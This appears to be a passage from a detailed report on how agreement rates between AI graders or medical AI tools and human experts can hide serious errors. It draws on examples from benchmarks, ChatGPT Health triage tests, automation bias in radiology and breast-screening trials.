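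The comparison between benchmarks is more troubling for anyone who relies on a single agreement rate. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench by kappa, and its agreement rate was within a percentage point of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On JudgeBench it ranked twentieth and picked the wrong answer about one time in three, compared with about one in 28 for Gemini. MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth on MT-Bench to fifth on JudgeBench. Progress between models can also be missing from MT-Bench scores. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 for all three.

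One reason is that MT-Bench measures taste, and people's tastes differ. Suppose two people agree on 81% of comparisons, and each disagrees with a common view independently and equally often. Each then disagrees with it about 11% of the time, so even a grader that always gave the common view would match either person on only about 89% of comparisons. Good and mediocre graders both score just below that limit. JudgeBench has no such limit because its labels don't depend on taste.

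Some graders were highly consistent and still biased. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the same comparisons (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect). The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a fair grader would choose each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem. A grader's agreement with itself across repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

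The best graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached kappas of 0.84 or more on both benchmarks with a marked right answer, and swapping the order of the answers changed their verdicts on only about 2% of JudgeBench pairs. They might have done better if the researchers had not suppressed the step-by-step reasoning of several models, including Gemini, to keep the comparison even. These results are good evidence that strong models can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one, but weaker evidence about serious errors. Agreement of 95.6% on JudgeBench still leaves about 15 mistakes in 350 pairs, and a single score per benchmark does not distinguish a mistake about a poem from one about a program that deletes files.

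### One set of disagreements, case by case

A confusion matrix shows more than a single agreement score because it counts every combination of the two reviewers' verdicts. The citation-checking study *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* included one for 521 bibliography fields. Its AI grader and a human agreed on 80.4% of them. Each field contained an entry that did not exactly match the true record, and the reviewers classified the error. "Fabricated" means the entry has no identifiable source. "Substituted" means it comes from a real but wrong source, such as another article. "Partially correct" means it overlaps with the truth, as when a list of authors is cut short.

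| | Human: fabricated | Human: partially correct | Human: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: fabricated | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| AI: partially correct | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| AI: substituted | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| Total | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The two reviewers' matches lie on the diagonal, and kappa for the whole table is 0.67.

The largest group of disagreements consists of 44 fields that the AI grader called fabricated and the human called partially correct. In 37 of them, a model had chosen a related but wrong reference type. BibTeX, a format for bibliographies, labels every reference with a type, such as "article" or the catch-all "misc". The sample contained 39 type fields in total.

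The second pattern concerns DOIs, the permanent identifiers for articles. A paper often has one DOI as a preprint and another as a published article. When a model gave the preprint's DOI, the AI grader called it substituted, and the human called it partially correct because both DOIs lead to the same work. The study attributes 29 disagreements to this pattern, but the matrix has only 16 fields, DOIs or otherwise, that the AI called substituted and the human called partially correct. The two patterns can therefore explain at most 53 of the 102 disagreements, not the 66 that the study reports.

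Somebody who wants to keep bad references out of a paper mainly needs to know whether an entry is wholly wrong. If "fabricated" and "substituted" both count as wrong, the human found 209 wrong entries and the AI caught 196 of them, a sensitivity of 94%. The AI labeled the other 13 partially correct. It also rejected 60 of the 312 entries that the human considered partially correct, so its specificity was 81%. In the remaining 29 disagreements, both reviewers rejected the entry and differed only on whether it was fabricated or substituted. Only 13 of the 102 disagreements would let a wrong entry through, so this grader is safer than its agreement rate suggests.

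A few of those 13 lenient verdicts, though, concerned DOIs that had the right publisher's code and looked plausible but led to the wrong article. The two reviewers agreed on only 62% of DOI fields, against 97% of titles. The researchers point out that kappa rises to 0.84 without the type and DOI fields. That supports their view that much of the disagreement is systematic, but a user who needs working DOIs cannot leave out the DOI field.

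The choice of fields also kept the agreement rate low. A text-matching program had already settled about 94% of all fields, and the AI graded only the rest. If the AI had graded every field and agreed with the human on all the easy ones, its agreement rate would have been about 99%, even though it made the same mistakes.

### When more than one rating is defensible

A rater could reasonably label a preprint's DOI either "partially correct" or "substituted". Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items with more than one defensible rating. If a human rater has to choose only one, the evaluator has no record that the other was also defensible, and will count an AI grader that chooses it as wrong.

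Suppose a study has 100 items, of which 80 have one defensible rating and 20 have two. One AI grader always gives a defensible rating, but on 10 of the ambiguous items it gives the one that the human did not. A second grader matches the human on all 20 ambiguous items but gives an indefensible rating on 10 of the clear ones. Both agree with the human on 90% of the items, but only the second made mistakes. Evaluators could tell the two graders apart by asking the human raters to mark every rating they would accept.

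Disagreement between experts also makes "human-level" agreement easier to reach than it sounds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms that human and AI peer reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 criticisms, and they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether the criticism was correct. But they both called it correct in 743 cases and both called it incorrect in only 36, and they split on the other 129. So in the 165 cases where at least one scientist called the criticism incorrect, both did only 22% of the time.

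Kim and colleagues then gave the same task to AI models and found that the models performed at or near the level of agreement between humans. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.9% agreement on correctness. However, a reviewer who called all 908 criticisms correct would match the average expert about 89% of the time. The 87.9% is therefore no evidence that the model can recognise a mistaken criticism, which is mainly what an editor would want it to do.

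### Graders in healthcare

In healthcare, where more of the errors could hurt someone, the published figures look similar. The review by Li and colleagues compares 13 studies that reported agreement rates between AI graders and experts. The rates range from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappa, which ranges from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. The lowest agreement rate comes from a task in which GPT-5.2 used four labels to classify how closely two biomedical terms correspond. The highest comes from a panel of four models scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. Agreement was generally higher on narrow factual checks than on open-ended ones. It was 89% for 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays, but 73% for ratings of mental-health counselling.

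The lowest kappa, 0.59, comes from a study in which DeepSeek-V3 graded conversations with patient educators and personalised discharge summaries. The agreement rate was 80%. Li and colleagues explain the gap by saying that kappa can be much lower when one rating category dominates. This effect is real, but a dominant category isn't needed to explain these figures, because 80% agreement on two evenly used labels gives a kappa of 0.60. A kappa of 0.59 would point to a dominant category only if there were three or more labels.

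Other results in the review relate more directly to serious errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but only 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. A test set with few altered concepts would have made the model look reliable. Some AI graders that checked diagnosis codes confused chronic conditions with new ones and so overestimated how well the coding models performed. AI graders that checked clinical summaries were poor at detecting hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support.

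Of the review's 54 studies on clinical decisions, 19 concern diagnosis and screening, but only eight evaluate treatment and five evaluate clinical safety and quality, where a wrong verdict would probably matter most. Many studies also report correlation instead of agreement, and the median correlation across 13 of them is 0.69. Correlation measures whether the AI and the experts rank answers in the same order. A grader that rated every answer one point safer than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them but could still pass every borderline answer they would reject.

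### Errors that models share

Evaluators often use several AI graders and trust a verdict more when they all agree. This works well if the graders make different mistakes. If three graders each miss 10% of serious cases independently, all three miss the same case only 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same cases, that rate stays at 10%, and the second and third graders make evaluators more confident without catching any more serious cases.

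An AI grader may share blind spots with the model it grades or the model it was trained to imitate. Li and colleagues warn that models from the same family often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge, so a GPT grader may miss errors that GPT models tend to make. Some developers also train small graders to imitate large ones. *Beyond Single-Turn* describes JudgeLM, whose graders agree with their "teacher" model more than 90% of the time, but that figure counts any mistakes copied from the teacher as agreement. In the MT-Bench experiment, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and the early Claude model gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher, although Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

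The peer-review study measured how often models from different companies make the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each review the papers, then compared individual criticisms from different reviewers. Two criticisms overlapped if they made the same point about the same part of a paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers overlapped, compared with 5% of pairs from an AI and a human and 3% of pairs from two humans.

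The researchers had 65,704 pairs to compare, so they used another AI grader, GPT-5.4, to decide which ones overlapped. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the researchers used these rates to correct their estimates. The correction greatly changes the figure for human pairs, because GPT-5.4 wrongly reports an overlap in 3.2% of non-overlapping pairs, and so about half of the overlaps it found between humans must have been false. The exact figure for humans is therefore uncertain, but the correction barely changes the figure for AI reviewers, and the difference between 21% and 3% is too large to come from the grader's mistakes alone.

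Much of the overlap consists of models noticing the same real problems rather than making the same mistakes, since the scientists considered more than 80% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct. Experts also rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

The criticisms that the AI reviewers missed are better evidence of shared blind spots. Of the human criticisms that experts rated highly on all three counts, a single AI reviewer made 36%, and at least one of the three made 59%. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have covered about 74%. Part of the shortfall may arise because some problems are hard for any reviewer to spot and because the instructions limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper. Even so, all three models missed the same 41% or so of these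 human criticisms, and an evaluator who checked only whether the models agreed with one another would not have found any of them.

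## Controlled experiments that change the case or what the reviewer sees

Comparing an AI's verdicts with human labels can show that they disagree, but seldom why. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one thing, such as how ill the patient is or whether the doctor sees the AI's answer, and keep everything else the same. If the verdict changes, they know the cause. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how many emergencies or wrong suggestions to include.

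### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it directs people to the right level of care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 case descriptions, or vignettes, under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. Each condition combined the patient's race and gender with whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance.

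Each prompt asked the tool to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians set the reference standard from clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (a version of kappa for more than two raters). For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring answers. The other half had a single right answer, and the tool did worst on the least and most urgent cases.

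| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 45 (35%) | – | 83 |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 119 (93%) | 8 | 1 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 123 (77%) | 2 | 35 |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 31 (48%) | 33 | – |
| Total | 480 | 318 (66%) | 43 | 119 |

In 33 of the 64 responses about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, an error called under-triage. It made the opposite error, over-triage, in 65% of the responses about people who could have stayed at home.

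The agreement rate for these 480 responses is 66%. In the other half of the test, about 462 of 480 responses fell within the range the physicians accepted, so the rate for the whole test is about 81%. A reader who saw only the 81% could not tell that the tool had missed more than half of the emergencies.

### An everyday mix of cases

Emergencies made up 13% of the responses with a single right answer, and they are probably much rarer among the questions people ask a chatbot. Suppose 1% of users have an emergency, 9% need a doctor within 48 hours, and 90% need a routine appointment or nothing. If the tool performs as it did in the test at each level of urgency, its agreement rate depends almost entirely on how many of that 90% need an appointment.

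| Could stay at home | Need a doctor within weeks | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 80% |
| 45% | 45% | 65% |
| 70% | 20% | 51% |

In every row, the agreement rate would be only half a percentage point lower if the tool missed every emergency. OpenAI could also raise the rate in the middle row from 65% to 91% without the tool finding one more emergency, by making it recognise people who can stay at home as reliably as it recognises those who need a routine appointment.

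The agreement rate also depends on how evaluators phrase the question. Suppose they ask only whether the tool and the physicians agree on sending someone to the emergency room. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), the tool sent none of the non-urgent patients there. With the mix in the middle row, agreement would then be about 97% instead of 65% for the same responses, and the tool would still miss 52% of emergencies.

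The 52% cannot be converted into a count of endangered users, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on real use. They later described their study as a stress test. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day, but that figure appeared in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) two days before the tool's launch and covers health questions to ChatGPT as a whole. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health.

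### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 emergency responses come from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The tool under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32.

A peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies in the original test, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The tool sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses, although OpenAI may have updated it in the two and a half weeks since the main test. Adding these responses to the original 64 lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. If the original test had used ketoacidosis and stroke instead of ketoacidosis and asthma, the rate would have been 8%.

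These rates differ because the researchers chose different emergencies, so none of them is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. The results by illness are more informative, and suggest that the tool recognises emergencies with unmistakable signs but can miss ones that are still developing. The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses amount to fewer than 960 independent tests, because changing the patient's race or gender usually didn't change the answer.

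The asthma label is also in some doubt. The patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide is high. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early warning sign but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient could speak in full sentences. The physicians considered the case an emergency, and the asthma guidelines they cite treat these measurements as signs of approaching respiratory failure. A physician who worked on a later replication did not think the emergency room was the only defensible answer. That objection is more persuasive for the version without measurements, where the carbon dioxide level is unknown.

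### Changing one detail

Adding measurements raised the tool's accuracy on vignettes with a single right answer from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because normal results stopped it from sending healthy people to a doctor. Performance on emergencies did not improve, with under-triage going from 15 of 32 responses to 18 of 32, a difference small enough to be chance. Under-triage of ketoacidosis went from none of 16 responses to five of 16, and the tool cited reassuring details, such as stable vital signs, in its explanations for those five. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the tool's continued under-triage of emergencies.

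In the most widely quoted result, comments from friends or relatives who played down the symptoms multiplied the odds that the tool would change its recommendation by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This result applies only to borderline vignettes, for which the physicians accepted two answers. The recommendation differed from the tool's baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with the comment and in eight of 240 without it. The simple ratio of those odds is about 4.5, while the figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario.

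The comments clearly influenced the tool, but there is little evidence that they made it miss emergencies. Of the 40 recommendations that changed, 21 moved towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In the more urgent vignettes with a single right answer, under-triage was slightly less common when a relative played down the symptoms (13.4% against 17.9%), though this difference too could be due to chance.

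Another experiment tested the crisis-line banner that ChatGPT Health is supposed to display when users mention suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the patient had a suicide method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. The recommended level of care was the same in both versions, so triage agreement could not reveal this failure.

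Across seven such scenarios, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Mount Sinai's researchers describe it as less likely to appear when the risk is higher. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses about patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 about patients with active thoughts but no method. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another, so the evidence for this pattern is weak, though the evidence that the banner is unreliable is much stronger.

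### OpenAI's objection and a retest on six models

OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company says it built the tool for conversations in which users can answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers instructed it to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information. The researcher Ruani replies in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* that a plausible risk of harm in a simulation is enough to justify stronger safeguards. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that the error rates they measured were probably a lower bound, because real users describe their symptoms less clearly than a physician does.

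Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran the 60 vignettes through six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left out the variations in race, relatives and so on. They tested each model in four formats, giving it either the original prompt or the same facts rewritten the way a patient might put them, and having it answer either with a letter for one of the four levels or in free text. Two AI graders converted the free-text answers into letters.

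| Format | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points between formats, while under-triage of emergencies tripled, from 16.7% in the best format to 50.0% in the worst. Because only four of the 60 vignettes were emergencies, that increase lowers overall accuracy by just 2.2 points. Someone who saw overall accuracy fall from 81.8% to 78.7% might dismiss the change as noise, even though most of it came from emergencies.

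It is less clear that patients would have been worse off with the free-text answers. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage received the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". The models had typically written that the patient should be seen the same day, and should go to the emergency room if, for example, a home test showed high ketones. The AI graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions. Across all vignettes, about 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency room depend on information the model did not have. The safety of such an answer depends on whether the patient follows the instructions, which a single-message test cannot show.

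The two AI graders gave different letters to 11.5% of all free-text answers to patient-style messages, but they disagreed much more often on the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements, in its original wording. One grader classified one of six answers as sending the patient to the emergency room, and the other classified five of the same six that way. The under-triage rate for that vignette was therefore 83% or 17%, depending on the grader.

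The answer format doesn't always affect results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma vignette, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 trials but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered in free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 trials when it chose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in free text. Both Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

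These results support OpenAI's view that one format cannot establish a general failure rate. They don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the researchers did not test. In the original data, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes without added variations, the asthma attack with measurements. That result is a fairer comparison for the 16.7% than the original 52%. With the original prompt, the six models sent that patient to the emergency room in every run. They had more trouble with the asthma attack without measurements, choosing the emergency letter in only four of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none of 12 with patient-style free text. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that version in 15 of 16 conditions.

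### Low agreement with few missed emergencies

A tool can also have a low agreement rate but miss few emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 112 psychiatric vignettes, divided equally among four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Averaged across the levels, the chatbots were right only 53% of the time, and on cases that needed an assessment within a week, less than 20%. But in 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case as more urgent than it was. They under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%, and in all 23 they still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

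ChatGPT Health had a higher agreement rate on its clear cases, 66%, but under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The two studies used different illnesses, so they don't provide a fair comparison of the products, but they show why a buyer should not assume that the tool with the higher agreement rate is safer. The 5.5% is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%, because the 415 responses cover only 28 different emergencies.

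The study also compares older and newer models from the same companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 points more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its sensitivity to emergencies was 3.6 points lower. From Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, overall accuracy fell 5.4 points while sensitivity to emergencies rose 7.1 points. With 28 emergencies per model, these changes in sensitivity amount to one or two vignettes, too few to establish a trend. Still, a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen a large improvement in Gemini and a decline in Claude Sonnet, and learned nothing about how either handles emergencies.

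Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, can be just as uninformative. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots each answered 150 questions about respiratory problems. Grok 4.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.84, which many researchers would call "almost perfect", but under-triaged 11 of 50 high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 had a weighted kappa of 0.92 and under-triaged four. On a scale with several levels, a rating one level too low counts as a near miss, even when it means recommending an appointment to a patient who needs an ambulance.

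As with the balanced X-ray sample, missed emergencies lower overall accuracy more when emergencies make up a larger share of the cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of 50 vignettes needed immediate care, and six models were right 89% of the time overall. Missing half of the emergencies in that test would lower accuracy by 25 points, compared with half a point in the everyday mix above. Because the test contains so many emergencies, the 89% does not measure how often the models would be right in practice.

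A correct recommendation can also come with a wrong explanation. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health was the most accurate system they tested, at 84.6%, but that 69.2% of its explanations contained substantial fabrication. An agreement rate based on the recommendation does not cover the explanation, which a patient may also act on.

### Showing the reviewer the AI's answer

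Other experiments change what the human receives rather than what the AI receives. Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to a first answer, and automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Both can raise agreement between the human and the AI without making either more accurate.

Suppose an AI and a human reviewer each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so their agreement rate is 82%. Now suppose the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first and copies it in half of the cases. They always agree in that half and still agree 82% of the time in the other half, so the overall agreement rate rises to 91%. The reviewer's accuracy remains 90%, but both are now wrong in 5.5% of cases instead of 1%. An evaluator who examines only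 the disagreements will find none of those shared errors.

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 paper by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

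| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because the researchers controlled the suggestions, this is good evidence that wrong advice misleads radiologists, including very experienced ones. It can't be used to estimate how many patients AI advice harms, since few hospitals would use a system that is wrong in 30% of cases. But a better system would make the problem harder to see in average accuracy. If the advice were wrong in 2% of cases and the very experienced radiologists reacted the same way, their average accuracy would be 81.6%, compared with 82.3% if the advice were always right. They might also check less carefully if the system rarely made mistakes.

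The same effect can distort the human labels that evaluators use as a reference standard. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, using subjective tasks where more than one label could be reasonable. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model in one of three forms. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster but did make them more confident, and annotators adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. Language models scored significantly higher when evaluated against labels from the assisted annotators than against labels from those who had worked alone.

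An evaluator could easily see such a rise as progress. For subjective tasks, it is hard to prove that the assisted labels are worse, because there is no outside standard for which label is right. But the assisted labels are no longer an independent check on the model. This also matters for real agreement figures, such as the 99.2% from the study of the company Doctronic, where the clinicians could see the AI's notes.

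Seeing an AI's advice can also make people more accurate. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which some clinical officers had help from a language model and others did not. In the 2,000 visit records that experts reviewed, the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI's help (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). Following the advice usually helps if it is usually better than what the clinician would have done alone. For the most serious alerts, the researchers also tracked whether the advice was good, whether the clinician followed it, and whether an expert panel considered that decision justified. Unlike a single agreement rate, these measures distinguish useful agreement from blind agreement.

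### Doctors who correct AI drafts

When doctors edit and sign a text drafted by AI, real agreement is harder to identify because every sentence they leave unchanged looks approved, whether or not they read it closely.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department that compared AI drafts of discharge documents with the signed versions. Researchers posted the trial on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. They randomly assigned 153 children to receive documents that staff had assembled from templates or documents that an AI had drafted and doctors had reviewed. They analysed 117 cases, 58 with AI drafts.

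Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of the 22 statements that the AI had added without support in the child's record. But they corrected only six of the 22 medical abbreviations that the AI had spelled out wrongly, leaving the other 16 in the signed documents. Perhaps an invented statement stands out to a doctor who has just treated the child, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like ordinary medical language.

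The researchers rated no discrepancy in any of the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents about equally well in both groups. But only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, and even if one in 20 such records had a serious error, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that doctors overlook some kinds of AI error much more than others, but weak evidence about how often an overlooked error is dangerous. Although the trial was randomized, it also can't show why doctors overlooked the abbreviations, because no comparison group checked the same mistakes in a text they believed a colleague had written.

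Results from GPT-4, now an old model, also show that a raw error count is a poor measure of harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Of these summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out relevant information. But the average potential for harm was only 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which reviewers saw a potential for permanent harm.

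Reviewers who don't know whether an AI wrote a text cannot favour it out of deference to a machine. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors judged discharge summaries without knowing whether an AI or a clinician had written them. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. This is evidence of the AI summaries' quality, but weaker evidence that the approved ones were free of serious errors, because doctors can approve a summary that contains an error they didn't notice.

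Editing does not always improve a draft. In a South Korean study that JUCM summarises, six emergency physicians wrote notes by hand and also edited AI drafts for the same 50 patients. The edited notes scored higher for completeness than the handwritten ones (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5), but lower than the unedited AI drafts (4.34). A hospital that wants to know what its doctors contribute has to keep the unedited drafts and check both versions against the patient's record. It can't learn from the number of edits which errors the doctors corrected, missed or introduced.

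## Breast screening, where later diagnoses show who was right

In breast screening, unlike in most comparisons of AI and human reviewers, later diagnoses can show who was right. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which is called double reading. If they disagree, a further reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration or a consensus discussion. Some clinics also arbitrate cases that both readers flag. If a recalled woman's new images still look suspicious, she has a biopsy, which shows whether she has cancer.

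Some women who get the all-clear notice a lump or other symptoms before their next appointment, and a cancer diagnosed then is called an interval cancer. Others turn out to have cancer at the next screening round, two or three years later. These diagnoses can reveal mistakes in cases where all the readers agreed, which discrepant resolution cannot do. Screening programmes are also large enough to study a condition that affects well under 1% of the women at each round.

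### From first reading to biopsy

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports ScreenTrustCAD, a study that added an AI system made by Lunit to this routine at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without access to the other verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and could see the AI's score and markings. They discussed the mammograms of 6,002 women and recalled 1,716 of them. Of those recalled, 414 had a biopsy and 269 had cancer, or 0.5% of all the women screened.

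Because the researchers recorded each first verdict separately, they could work out what other combinations of readers would have found.

| First readers | Women discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

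Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have led to 868 more discussions but 73 fewer recalls, and the hospital would have found 11 more cancers. The study took place in a working clinic, but it covered only one hospital with one make of X-ray machine, and Lunit partly funded it. It also excluded women with breast implants, because nobody had validated the AI for them. According to Karolinska Institutet (2023), the hospital began using an AI-supported radiologist for screening in June 2023.

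### Agreement that barely depends on cancer

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later followed the flags through to diagnosis in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, which covers 54,991 women and 235 cancers.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Recalled after discussion | Cancers (share of those recalled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
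| The AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The paper's abstract does not give an agreement rate, but these counts are enough to calculate one. The two radiologists gave the same first verdict on 95.5% of the women, and the AI matched a radiologist on 93.2%, averaged over the two. Both figures are high mainly because neither the radiologists nor the AI flagged 90% of the women. A reader who never flagged a mammogram would have matched a radiologist 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the radiologists matched each other.

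The AI flagged 217 of the 235 cancers. If it had missed all 217 and changed nothing else, its agreement with the radiologists would have dropped by only 0.2 percentage points, because cancer is so rare in screening. If it had missed just the 19 cancers that only it flagged, its agreement rate would have risen. An evaluator who used the two radiologists as the reference standard would have counted those 19 flags as false alarms.

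The AI also failed to flag 18 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged. The 19 and the 18 look much the same in the table of agreement and disagreement, and it took biopsies to tell them apart.

### What the panels did with the AI's flags

The Stockholm panel recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women it recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in the AI's group. That ratio may overstate how much better the AI's flags were, because a panel that recalls only the most convincing cases will find cancer in a larger share of them. The AI's lead is smaller when all flags are counted. Cancer was diagnosed in 1.0% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 0.5% of those flagged by a single radiologist.

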